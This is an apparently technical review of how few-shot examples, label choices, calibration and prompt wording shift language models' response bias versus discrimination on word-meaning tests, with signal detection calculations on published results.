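Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in prompts with 16 examples of each class and used 100 test items per dataset. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions did not fall below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label. Kossen and colleagues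 disagree, because smaller models in their tests also learned reversed labels to some extent. However, these models remained less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels, even when given more examples.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with eight examples, scored by the usual labels:

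| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Entailment between sentences (MNLI) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Whether two questions are paraphrases (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

The paraphrase task is the most like WiC. The model scored 31 points higher on it when given examples with reversed labels than when given no examples, so most of the gain from examples cannot have come from correct labels. The examples may have shown the model which distinction to make, or changed how often it answered "yes".

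Krishna Kumar argues that a few examples cannot redefine labels in models of this size, partly because no answer was ever both correct and consistent with the reversed labels. This would be true of any model, since a reversed label is always wrong. The accuracies are better evidence. On SST-2, about half of the answers followed the reversed labels, so the examples weakened the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" without replacing them.

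More examples might help a model learn reversed labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with just over a billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks.

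Examples in the prompt can also help larger recent models override associations from training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests models on images of things with unusual colours or numbers of parts. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B gave the correct answers a much higher probability, while their answers for ordinary images hardly changed.

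### Examples that favour one answer

In a more extreme experiment, Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all eight examples the same label. One task was to classify descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat. When every example was labeled "cat", six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, but it was 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog". The test sets were small, but the differences are very large.

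The models could still recognize a dog from its description. Liu applied the last step of Llama-3.2-1B, which converts internal states into word probabilities, to the states in its earlier layers. In layers 9 to 11 of 16, "dog" was more probable than "cat" for nearly every dog description, but by layer 14 this was true for none of them. A low score here is almost no evidence of what the model knows.

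Liu also used five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex". Four of the models gave these labels a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Base models seem to use the labels in the examples as a list of possible answers. The effect was weaker in one instruction-tuned Llama model when the prompt used the model's normal chat format, but this varied between model families.

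A prompt whose examples all have the same label can arise by accident. Qorib and colleagues drew four demonstrations at random and used them for the whole test. If half of the available items have each label, all four will share a label in about one such draw out of eight. A model that always repeated that label would score 50% on WiC, however well it could distinguish word senses. Even a single example's label can affect performance. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), most models did best on entailment tasks when that label was "entailment", though one model showed no significant effect. An accuracy score alone cannot measure this kind of response bias.

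### Invented words

A model cannot have learned an invented word in training, so any success with it must depend on the prompt. In an early case from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the prompt gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented verb, "to screeg", and the model wrote a sentence with "screeghed". Earlier parts of the prompt defined and used other invented words, so the paper describes the test as few-shot for the task but one-shot for the word.

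Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *WinoDict*, built a larger test from sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one of them, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". The researchers replaced "feared" with "plested", added a dictionary definition of "plest", and checked whether the model still took "they" to mean the councilmen. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had the following accuracies on the 180 items from the older of their two sources:

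| Version of the sentence | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word, no definition | 92.8% | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| Invented word with a definition | 65.9% | 75.4% | 78.6% |

With no definition of the invented word, PaLM scored 52.0%, about the same as guessing. Human volunteers scored 91.7% with the definition.

The definition is part of the test item, so it appears even in the zero-shot prompt. The demonstrations are random other items and should not explain the word being tested. PaLM's score rose from 65.9% to 78.6% with demonstrations, probably because they helped it use the definition. Current models can benefit in a similar way. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, with reasoning switched off, could work out positions in a network from information in the prompt.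 Examples improved its accuracy substantially, to over 80% with 32 examples.

A model can also infer a word's meaning without a definition. Karjus (2023), in *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs*, gave GPT-4 sentences in which "zoorplick" stood for a bear, glue or a thief. GPT-4 could not suggest a meaning from the word alone. Three or four sentences were enough for "glue" and "thief" in English, Estonian and Turkish, while "bear" took more because GPT-4 confused it with other wild predators. GPT-4 had written the sentences itself, which may have made the task easier.

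In all three cases, GPT-4 only had to match a new string to a familiar concept. Eisenschlos and colleagues tried to rule this out in WinoDict by writing 20 items about meanings that have no single English word, such as wearing a garment for the first time (*estrenar* in Spanish). PaLM scored 76.0% on them with five examples in the prompt. This suggests that PaLM could use a definition without finding an English synonym, though 20 items is a very small sample.

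Knowing a word includes knowing where it can go in a sentence. English speakers, for example, tend not to put "asleep" and similar adjectives before a noun ("the asleep child"). *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models follow this pattern with familiar words but do not extend it to invented ones. GPT-5.4 preferred the position before the noun for 75% of invented adjectives of this type and 65% of other invented adjectives. This may be because the models did not recognize the invented words as the same type as "asleep".

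### Rare real words

If a model answers correctly about a rare real word, it may have learned the word in training, worked out the meaning from the word's parts, or used information in the prompt. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of new Korean words, shows how much the last two can contribute. When models were given only the word, their accuracy was 37% for institutional terms and 27% for colloquial ones. Two-thirds of the institutional terms consist of several nouns that together reveal the meaning, whereas half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations. Adding a sentence that contained the word raised accuracy by 13 points for institutional terms and by 20 or 21 for the other groups. Even a correct zero-shot answer therefore does not prove that a model had encountered the word in training.

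Running the same prompt twice, once with a real word and once with an invented word in its place, gives an estimate of how much stored knowledge contributes. In WinoDict, PaLM scored 93.8% on the original words and 78.6% on the invented ones when the prompt included a definition and five examples. Familiarity with the real words therefore added about 15 points, even though the prompt defined them. If a model scored no higher with a rare word than with an invented one, the comparison would give no evidence that the model had known the rare word.

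Prior knowledge can also lower a score. When Eisenschlos and colleagues gave existing words new meanings, PaLM's accuracy was 75.6%, slightly lower than for invented words. On items from their second source, accuracy was 68.5% for invented words and 60.4% for existing words with new meanings. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) reports that models which learn invented names for objects in pictures use those names less when the object already has a familiar name. Such errors are a sign that the model knows the usual word or meaning.

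### When a few-shot score is evidence of prior knowledge

If the examples only show the form of the answer, a few-shot score that is higher than the zero-shot score is still good evidence of what the model already knew, and better evidence than a zero-shot score lowered by many invalid replies. The same is usually true if the examples show which distinction the question is about, since the model still has to know the senses of the test words.

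Examples that show which label stands for which category are also mostly harmless, because a model that learns what "foo" stands for must still sort the test items. With enough examples, though, the model may learn the categories themselves. Kossen and colleagues showed this with private messages between two of the researchers, which could not have been in any training data. Given examples of who wrote what, nearly all the models they tested identified the author of a new message more often than chance. In a test of word meaning, this is more likely to be a problem when the examples are numerous or resemble the test items. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) uses a suitable check, a simple program that labels each text according to the most similar examples. If such a program does as well as the language model, the model's score is not evidence of prior knowledge.

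The examples in a prompt can change how often the model gives each answer. This can raise or lower accuracy without adding any knowledge, so the score is hard to interpret until the researcher has measured the change. If the examples supply information about the tested word, a correct answer shows that the model can learn from a prompt, but not that it already knew the word.

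## Telling a change of bias from a change of discrimination

Like language models, people may favour one answer over another. Psychologists usually measure this with signal detection theory, which describes a set of yes/no answers with two numbers. Discrimination is how well the answers separate the two kinds of item, and response bias is the tendency to favour one answer whatever the item.

### Hits, false alarms, d′ and the criterion

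Suppose that "same" is the positive answer in a WiC test. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of "same" items that the model labels "same". The false-alarm rate is the share of "different" items that it labels "same". The model in the earlier 20-item example had a hit rate of 6 in 10 and a false-alarm rate of 2 in 10.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory behind the two numbers. The observer answers "yes" when an item's evidence for "yes" exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The evidence varies between items and forms a bell curve for each kind of item. Better discrimination means that the curves overlap less, while a change of bias only moves the threshold.

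To get from the two rates to the curves, we need a function called z. It converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A share p of the curve lies to the left of z(p), so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

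For the 20-item example, d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09, and c is −½ (0.25 − 0.84) = 0.29. The distance in standard deviations between the peaks of the two curves is d′, which is 0 for a model that cannot tell the items apart. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c. A positive c means a bias towards "no" and a negative c a bias towards "yes".

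This is how the same discrimination (d′ = 1) can lead to very different accuracies on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item:

| c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% | 69% | 62% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| 2 | 7% | 1% | 53% |

Two models can also reach nearly the same accuracy with opposite biases. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example from a test of whether models use a software tool when they should. Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, and Phi used it for most items.

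The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same spread. If they don't, d′ will change somewhat when only the threshold moves. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to test this assumption.

### The Turkish idiom study

The Turkish test by Karakaş and Şimşek divides its 147 sentences into three groups of 49: idiomatic phrases such as "gave inspiration", literal uses of the same verbs, and unrelated sentences with no such idiom. Two annotators checked every sentence and label.

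The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, all fairly small instruction-tuned models. They do not say whether GPT-OSS, which can reason before it answers, did so here. Every prompt was in Turkish and defined the two categories. The one-shot prompt added a pair of example sentences, such as two that use the same verb to mean "feel" ("felt great respect") and "hear" ("heard the sound"). The few-shot prompt contained such pairs for several verbs. No test sentence appeared among the examples.

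The table shows how many sentences in each group the models labelled idiomatic. Only the first column of counts consists of correct answers.

| Model and prompt | Idiomatic (of 49) | Literal, same verbs (of 49) | Unrelated (of 49) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, zero-shot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS, one-shot | 41 | 13 | 5 | 82.3% |
| GPT-OSS, few-shot | 42 | 12 | 4 | 84.4% |
| Qwen, zero-shot | 6 | 7 | 4 | 63.3% |
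| Qwen, one-shot | 24 | 0 | 2 | 81.6% |
| Qwen, few-shot | 35 | 1 | 6 | 85.7% |
| Llama, zero-shot | 0 | 2 | 1 | 64.6% |
| Llama, one-shot | 43 | 35 | 26 | 54.4% |
| Llama, few-shot | 43 | 19 | 24 | 66.7% |

Zero-shot accuracy ranged from 63% to 67%, and no model beat the 66.7% that a program would score by always answering "no". Answer formatting did not cause these poor results, since only two replies lacked a valid label.

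With the one-shot prompt, Llama went from almost never answering "yes" to answering "yes" for 104 of the 147 sentences, including more than half of the unrelated ones. Its accuracy fell by 10 points, although it now found 43 of the 49 idioms. Qwen still leaned towards "no". It found only about half of the idioms but wrongly labelled just two other sentences as idiomatic.

Llama with the few-shot prompt, GPT-OSS without examples, and the program that always answers "no" all had exactly the same accuracy. But Llama found 43 idioms, GPT-OSS found three, and the program would find none.

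### Discrimination and bias in the Turkish results

Karakaş and Şimşek do not report d′ or c, so the values below were calculated from their counts for this report.

Llama's zero-shot hit rate is 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the formulas need a correction. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Llama's hit rate becomes 0.5/50 = 0.01 and its false-alarm rate 3.5/99 = 0.035. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared this method in simulations with one that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. Adding 0.5 to every count usually gave more accurate estimates of d′, though they were too low on average, especially when the criterion was extreme.

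| Model | Zero-shot d′ | One-shot d′ | Few-shot d′ | Zero-shot c | One-shot c | Few-shot c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.33 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.64 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.07 | 1.93 | 1.99 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 2.07 | −0.72 | −0.49 |

Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the examples mainly moved the models' decision boundary, changing how readily they answered "yes". The criterion did move a great deal, most of all for Llama, whose c fell by about 2.8 between the zero-shot and one-shot prompts. But d′ also rose sharply for all three models, so a change of bias explains only part of the difference in their answers.

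A change of bias alone does not explain GPT-OSS's few-shot results. If its d′ had stayed at 0.33 while its criterion moved to the few-shot value, it would have labelled about 28 of the idiomatic sentences and 44 of the others as idiomatic. It actually labelled 42 of the idiomatic sentences and 16 of the others that way.

A lower threshold should produce more hits and more false alarms, but from zero-shot to few-shot, Qwen's hits rose from 6 to 35 while its false alarms fell from 11 to 7. A change in threshold also cannot explain Llama's improvement from one-shot to few-shot, where it had the same 43 hits but 18 fewer false alarms.

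The zero-shot values of d′ are imprecise because z changes very quickly for rates near 0. If Llama had found one idiom instead of none, its d′ would have been −0.07 rather than −0.52. In the one-shot setting, where Qwen's hit rate was close to a half, one more hit would have changed its d′ by only 0.05. Llama's negative value is therefore no reason to think that it reversed the two categories.

The correction also causes a problem here because the groups differ in size. A program that always answered "no" would get a d′ of 0.25, despite having no discrimination. GPT-OSS's zero-shot value of 0.33 is barely higher.

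The size of each gain is therefore uncertain, but discrimination was probably not as good without examples. If Qwen had a d′ of 2.0 and a threshold so strict that it found only 6 idioms, we would expect less than one false alarm among the other 98 sentences, but it made 11.

A combined d′ can also hide differences between models. GPT-OSS and Qwen both have a few-shot d′ of about 2.0, but most of GPT-OSS's false alarms were literal uses of the tested verbs, while most of Qwen's were unrelated sentences. Without the unrelated sentences, d′ is 1.7 for GPT-OSS and 2.4 for Qwen. The literal uses are the better test of whether a model distinguishes two meanings of a verb.

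For comparison, the researchers trained BERTurk, a smaller Turkish model, on tens of thousands of labelled sentences. The better of its two versions found 39 idioms with 10 false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. GPT-OSS and Qwen did almost as well with a few examples in the prompt.

These results don't show where the improvement came from. The examples used some of the tested verbs, so they may have supplied information about those verbs as well as clarifying the question. The zero-shot prompt also put the sentence before the definitions, while the other prompts put it after them, so part of the gain may come from the change of order. To find out, the researchers could keep the order fixed and use examples with none of the tested verbs.

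### How examples and instructions affect other tasks

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether examples improve discrimination. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock scored each text by the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, then calculated d′ from how often an AI text scored higher than a human one. Because this d′ comes from comparing scores rather than final answers, it does not depend on the threshold for choosing between the answers.

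Sixteen examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 comparisons on short chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. In a separate experiment, Laubrock told the models what share of the texts an AI had written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average but changed d′ by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. Examples can therefore improve discrimination, while information about the share of AI texts mainly shifts bias.

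Laubrock thinks the examples showed the models which properties went with which answer, rather than giving them a new ability, because probes of the models' internal states could already separate the texts. The same may be true of the Turkish study, where a model might know both uses of a verb but not where the researchers drew the line between idiomatic and literal.

Instructions seem to affect bias more than discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different standing instructions and measured how well they refused unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. The type of instruction explained 28.6% of the variation in bias (c) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of that in discrimination (d′). All 13 models were more inclined to refuse when the instruction emphasized refusal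 than when it emphasized helpful answers. The recent models in the set, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were tested on only about 30 requests per instruction.

Examples can also make a bias worse. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o classified students as "sensing" or "intuitive" learners, and it already tended to answer "sensing" without examples. With examples in the prompt, it correctly identified 112 of the 114 sensing learners but none of the 39 intuitive ones.

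A model may be biased towards "no" because it requires strong evidence before it accepts a claim, or because it prefers the word "no" itself. To distinguish these causes, Dong and colleagues also asked questions for which "no" had the opposite meaning, such as whether using a tool would be a mistake. If t is the strictness of the threshold and b is the preference for "no", the measured bias is t + b for the original question and t − b for the reversed one. Half the sum gives t, and half the difference gives b. In 4 of the 16 open models they tested this way, the bias came mostly from a preference for "no". The other 12 still had strict thresholds after the researchers subtracted that preference.

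A WiC test could do this too, by asking in one version whether the meanings are the same and in another whether they differ. In the Turkish study, 1 always meant "idiomatic", so a preference for the digit 0 would look the same as a strict standard for calling an expression idiomatic.

### Contextual calibration

Researchers can also try to correct a bias before they score the answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced contextual calibration, which estimates the bias by replacing the test item with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label the same probability for that input.

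In one of their prompts, two labelled film reviews preceded the test item. When the test item was "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". The method divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", then picks the label with the larger result. If GPT-3 gives "Positive" a probability of 58% for a real review, the adjusted scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". The threshold for answering "Positive" has in effect risen from 50% to 61.8%.

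With two labels, this is the same as subtracting a constant from the log odds of every item:

adjusted log odds = ln(p_yes / p_no) − ln(q_yes / q_no)

Contextual calibration divides each label's probability for the real item by its probability for an empty one. The divisor is the same for every item, so the items stay in the same order. Calibration can therefore correct a badly placed threshold, but it cannot improve discrimination. If accuracy rises substantially, the model could already separate the items better than its original answers suggested.

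Zhao and colleagues traced much of GPT-3's bias to the examples in the prompt. The model was more likely to output labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. With three positive examples followed by a negative one, it output "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. It was also more likely to output labels that were common words in its training text.

Calibration helped much more on some tasks than on others. With four examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it raised accuracy only from 58.7% to 60.4%, and with eight examples it lowered accuracy slightly.

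WiC also requires a comparison of two sentences, so "N/A" is a poor choice of empty input. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model may treat two copies of "N/A" as a genuine match. In WiC, the model could then favour "same" for a good reason, and the method would wrongly count this as bias. The paper's alternative, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the average label scores over a set of real test items, without using the correct answers.

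They tested both methods on WiC with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, a model from 2023, using one-shot prompts. The accuracies are averages over five choices of examples:

| Model | No calibration | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 50.7% | 50.6% | 61.1% |
| PaLM 2-L | 51.4% | 55.6% | 64.8% |

Without calibration, both models seemed to be guessing. Batch calibration showed that both could separate the items somewhat, though not well. If calibration placed the threshold exactly midway between the two classes, the calibrated accuracies correspond to a d′ of about 0.6 for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one. GPT-3's chance-level result on WiC might also have been partly due to bias, but we can't tell from its accuracy alone.

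Batch calibration works best when the test set contains similar numbers of each kind of item. Only a third of the sentences in the Turkish test are idiomatic, so a high average score for "not idiomatic" would partly reflect the larger number of non-idiomatic sentences. Correcting for the whole score as if it were bias could make the model choose "idiomatic" too often.

Recent work uses these methods partly to diagnose bias. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses batch calibration to find where a bias arises, not to offer a practical remedy. *TriCalRAG* (2026), which tests models on diagnosing computer failures, uses both methods to check whether label bias explains very lopsided answers.

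*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most calibration methods handle only single-token labels and cannot correct freely generated text without label probabilities. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that they all need a fixed set of labels. These limits make calibration hard to use with a chat model that reasons at length and returns only text. Researchers can still calculate d′ and c for such a model, because these require only a count of its final answers.

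## How the wording of the question changes what is measured

Rewording a prompt may or may not change the question it poses. In a WiC prompt, replacing "Target word:" with "WORD -", or "Sentence 1" with "Sentence A", leaves the correct answer to every item unchanged. Replacing "the same meaning" with "related meanings" changes the question. The two senses of "excite" are different but related, so the correct answer to that item arguably changes from "no" to "yes".

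If a model's answers change when only the format of the prompt does, either the model or the scoring is unstable. Different answers to a different question may mean that the model understood the new question. It can be hard to tell whether a paraphrase changes the question. For example, "alike in meaning" sets a looser standard than "the same in meaning". A reasonable check is whether a careful person would give the same answer to every item under both wordings.

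### Identical, similar and related meanings

The GPT-4o results on WiC given earlier came from a prompt that used the words "the same". Hayashi also tried seven other adjectives and tested three more models, all from 2023 or 2024, with zero-shot prompts. Four of the adjectives asked about sameness and four about difference. For the second group, Hayashi reversed the answers before scoring them, so a "yes" to "distinct" counted as "different". Accuracy on the 1,400 test items was as follows:

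| Adjective | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 61.6% | 75.5% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| the same | 66.1% | 76.9% | 61.1% | 66.1% |
| similar | 65.1% | 77.6% | 58.6% | 65.3% |
| related | 59.2% | 75.9% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| distinct | 49.9% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| different | 60.3% | 76.5% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| dissimilar | 64.7% | 75.6% | 55.2% | 53.2% |
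| unrelated | 61.9% | 73.1% | 50.7% | 61.1% |

GPT-4o scored between 73.1% and 77.6% across the adjectives used in the question, while Llama fell from 63.3% with "identical" to about chance (50.7%) with "unrelated". The ranking of the models also depended on the adjective. Mistral beat GPT-3.5 by 3.2 points with "identical", tied with it at 66.1% with "the same", and scored 3.3 points lower with "related".

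Accuracy is a fair measure for only some of these questions. The WiC labels record whether two uses of a word have the same sense, so a model that correctly calls two different senses "related" is marked wrong. A model that distinguishes the adjectives should answer "same" more often as the standard loosens. Its recall for "same" should rise, and its precision should fall because more of those answers will be wrong under the WiC labels.

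When the adjective in the question changed from "identical" to "related", GPT-4o's recall rose from 68.6% to 86.4% and its precision fell from 79.6% to 71.4%, as expected. Hayashi measured how well each model followed the expected order with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of adjectives and equals 1 if all the pairs are in order. The averages were 1.00 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for GPT-3.5, 0.83 for Mistral and 0.71 for Llama.

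A high correlation shows that a model responds to the adjective, but not necessarily that it can distinguish senses. A program that ignored the sentences and answered "same" at random, more often for looser adjectives, would also get the recall figures in the right order. Discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c) separate the two abilities. They follow from Hayashi's recall figures, with "same" as the positive answer:

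| Adjective | GPT-4o hits / false alarms | d′ | c | Llama hits / false alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 69% / 18% | 1.42 | 0.22 | 60% / 34% | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| the same | 73% / 19% | 1.49 | 0.14 | 42% / 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| similar | 79% / 24% | 1.52 | −0.04 | 86% / 68% | 0.59 | −0.77 |
| related | 86% / 35% | 1.49 | −0.35 | 96% / 91% | 0.43 | −1.53 |

GPT-4o separated the items about equally well with every wording. Only its threshold for answering "same" changed, in the direction that the wording called for. Llama's threshold changed much more and not always in the right direction, since it was stricter with "the same" than with "identical". In the validation set of 638 items, changing "the same" to "similar" switched 326 of Llama's answers from "different" to "same", but only 32 of GPT-4o's.

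Bias also explains most of the reversal between Mistral and GPT-3.5. With "identical", their d′ values were nearly equal (0.84 and 0.83), but GPT-3.5 had the stricter threshold (c of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for Mistral) and missed more of the "same" items. With "related", both models answered "same" too often by WiC's standard, and Mistral did so more often.

The questions about difference provide the reversed version of WiC that Dong and colleagues' method needs. GPT-4o's criterion was 0.14 with "the same" and −0.15 with "different". Half the sum is about 0, so its standard of sameness was balanced, and half the difference is about 0.15, so it slightly preferred to answer F. Llama's criteria were 0.52 and 1.86, which suggests a very strict standard and a preference for T. When asked whether the meanings were different, Llama answered T for 95% of the items with the same meaning.

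An inconsistency in Hayashi's published template complicates these results. The adjective in the opening sentence changes, but the instruction is always to answer T "if the meanings correspond to identical meanings". If the experiments used the template as printed, the "related" prompt contained two different standards. GPT-4o's answers evidently still changed with the adjective, though a consistent prompt might have had a larger effect. The contradiction could also explain some of the smaller models' erratic answers. The comparison between models is also inexact because Llama and Mistral received slightly modified templates to control the form of their output.

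### Three ways to ask about entailment

Greco and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all of them now old, on three questions about pairs of verbs:

| Question | What the model must decide | Permitted answers for "snore" and "sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which verb entails the other | "Snore" entails "sleep"; "sleep" entails "snore"; no entailment |
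| Indirect | Which verb is X and which is Y in a defined relation F | (snore, sleep); (sleep, snore); F cannot be satisfied |
| Negated | Whether "not sleep" entails "not snore" | Yes; no |

The direct question also tests how the model interprets the word "entail". In everyday English, the word can mean "involve", as in a job that entails travel, and that sense gives little indication of which of two verbs entails the other. A model might encode the fact that everyone who snores is asleep and still put the verbs in the wrong order. The indirect question avoids the word but requires the model to apply an abstract definition. The negated question keeps the word and adds negation, but the model no longer has to choose which verb entails the other.

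The main test used 116,842 entailing pairs from WordNet, with a gloss for each verb, and equally many unrelated pairs. A program that always answered "no entailment" would score 50%. Besides the zero-shot prompts, the researchers tried two sets of four demonstrations. One set came from HyperLex, a collection of word pairs that people had rated for how far one is a type of the other. The other had one pair for each of four kinds of entailment described by the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, such as "limp" and "walk". These are the accuracies of three of the models:

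| Model and question | Zero-shot | HyperLex examples | Fellbaum examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 14.4% | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-3.5, indirect | 8.2% | 39.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-3.5, negated | 62.9% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, direct | 57.1% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, indirect | 33.4% | 63.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, negated | 60.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, direct | 42.2% | 35.8% | 29.0% |
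| Llama 2 7B, indirect | 67.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, negated | 53.9% | 53.9% | 52.6% |

The highest accuracy for any model was 72.2%, which Mistral reached on the indirect question with the HyperLex examples.

The indirect scores are hard to interpret because the printed definition contradicts the scoring. Under that definition, a pair (X, Y) is correct when anyone who does Y must also be doing X. Anyone who is snoring is also sleeping, so the correct pair is (sleep, snore). But the scoring rule expects the entailing verb first, as in (snore, sleep), and seven of the eight example answers follow that order. A model that applied the definition correctly would get every entailing pair wrong.

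GPT-3.5 may have done something close to this. Its scores imply that without examples it named a pair for every unrelated item and gave the expected order for only 16% of the entailing items. If it also named a pair for every entailing item, about 84% of its answers to those items fit the definition but were scored as wrong. With the HyperLex examples, it gave the expected order 80% of the time, so it may have learned the order from them rather than anything about verbs. Llama 2 went the other way, from 86% to about 10%.

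On the direct question, Llama 3's accuracy was almost the same with either set of examples, but its errors were very different:

| Llama 3, direct question | Entailing pairs correct | Unrelated pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17% | 97% |
| HyperLex examples | 40% | 92% |
| Fellbaum examples | 85% | 47% |

The demonstrations for this question were all entailing pairs, and their wording left out the option of "no entailment", so they may have encouraged Llama 3 to find entailments everywhere. But with either set of demonstrations, Mistral and NeuralChat, a model from Intel based on Mistral, found no entailments and scored exactly 50%, although NeuralChat had scored 62.2% without any. One Fellbaum demonstration also has the wrong glosses. It is meant to show that giving someone a thing causes them to have it, but the prompt defines "give" as guiding or directing and "have" as causing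 someone to act.

Greco and colleagues also tested 380 related and 380 unrelated verb pairs from HyperLex, without glosses. Scores were often lower, which they suggest may be due to the missing glosses. But the related pairs in HyperLex include synonyms and antonyms, so this test differs from the WordNet test in other ways too. Llama 3's accuracy on the direct question was lower on HyperLex than on WordNet without examples (40.5% vs. 57.1%) but higher with the HyperLex examples (71.1% vs. 66.0%). Measuring the effect of glosses would require testing the same pairs with and without them.

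### Spacing, labels and paraphrases

Some formatting changes have large effects even though they don't change the question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied punctuation, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. They tested models such as Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt had one or five demonstrations, which stayed the same in every format.

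With ten random prompt formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gaps exceeded 70. In a task that involved sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not eliminate these gaps. When one format was worse than another for one model, it was also worse for a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship.

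The 4.3% and 82.6% came from comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. When Sclar and colleagues checked whether the generated text began with the correct answer, they got the opposite result for the stereotype task, 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without. Which format did better therefore depended on how the researchers determined the model's answer.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, varying the wording of the instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how well model rankings agreed across paraphrases. W is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. For ten simple language tasks, such as finding rhymes and homophones,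 W was only 0.27 to 0.54.

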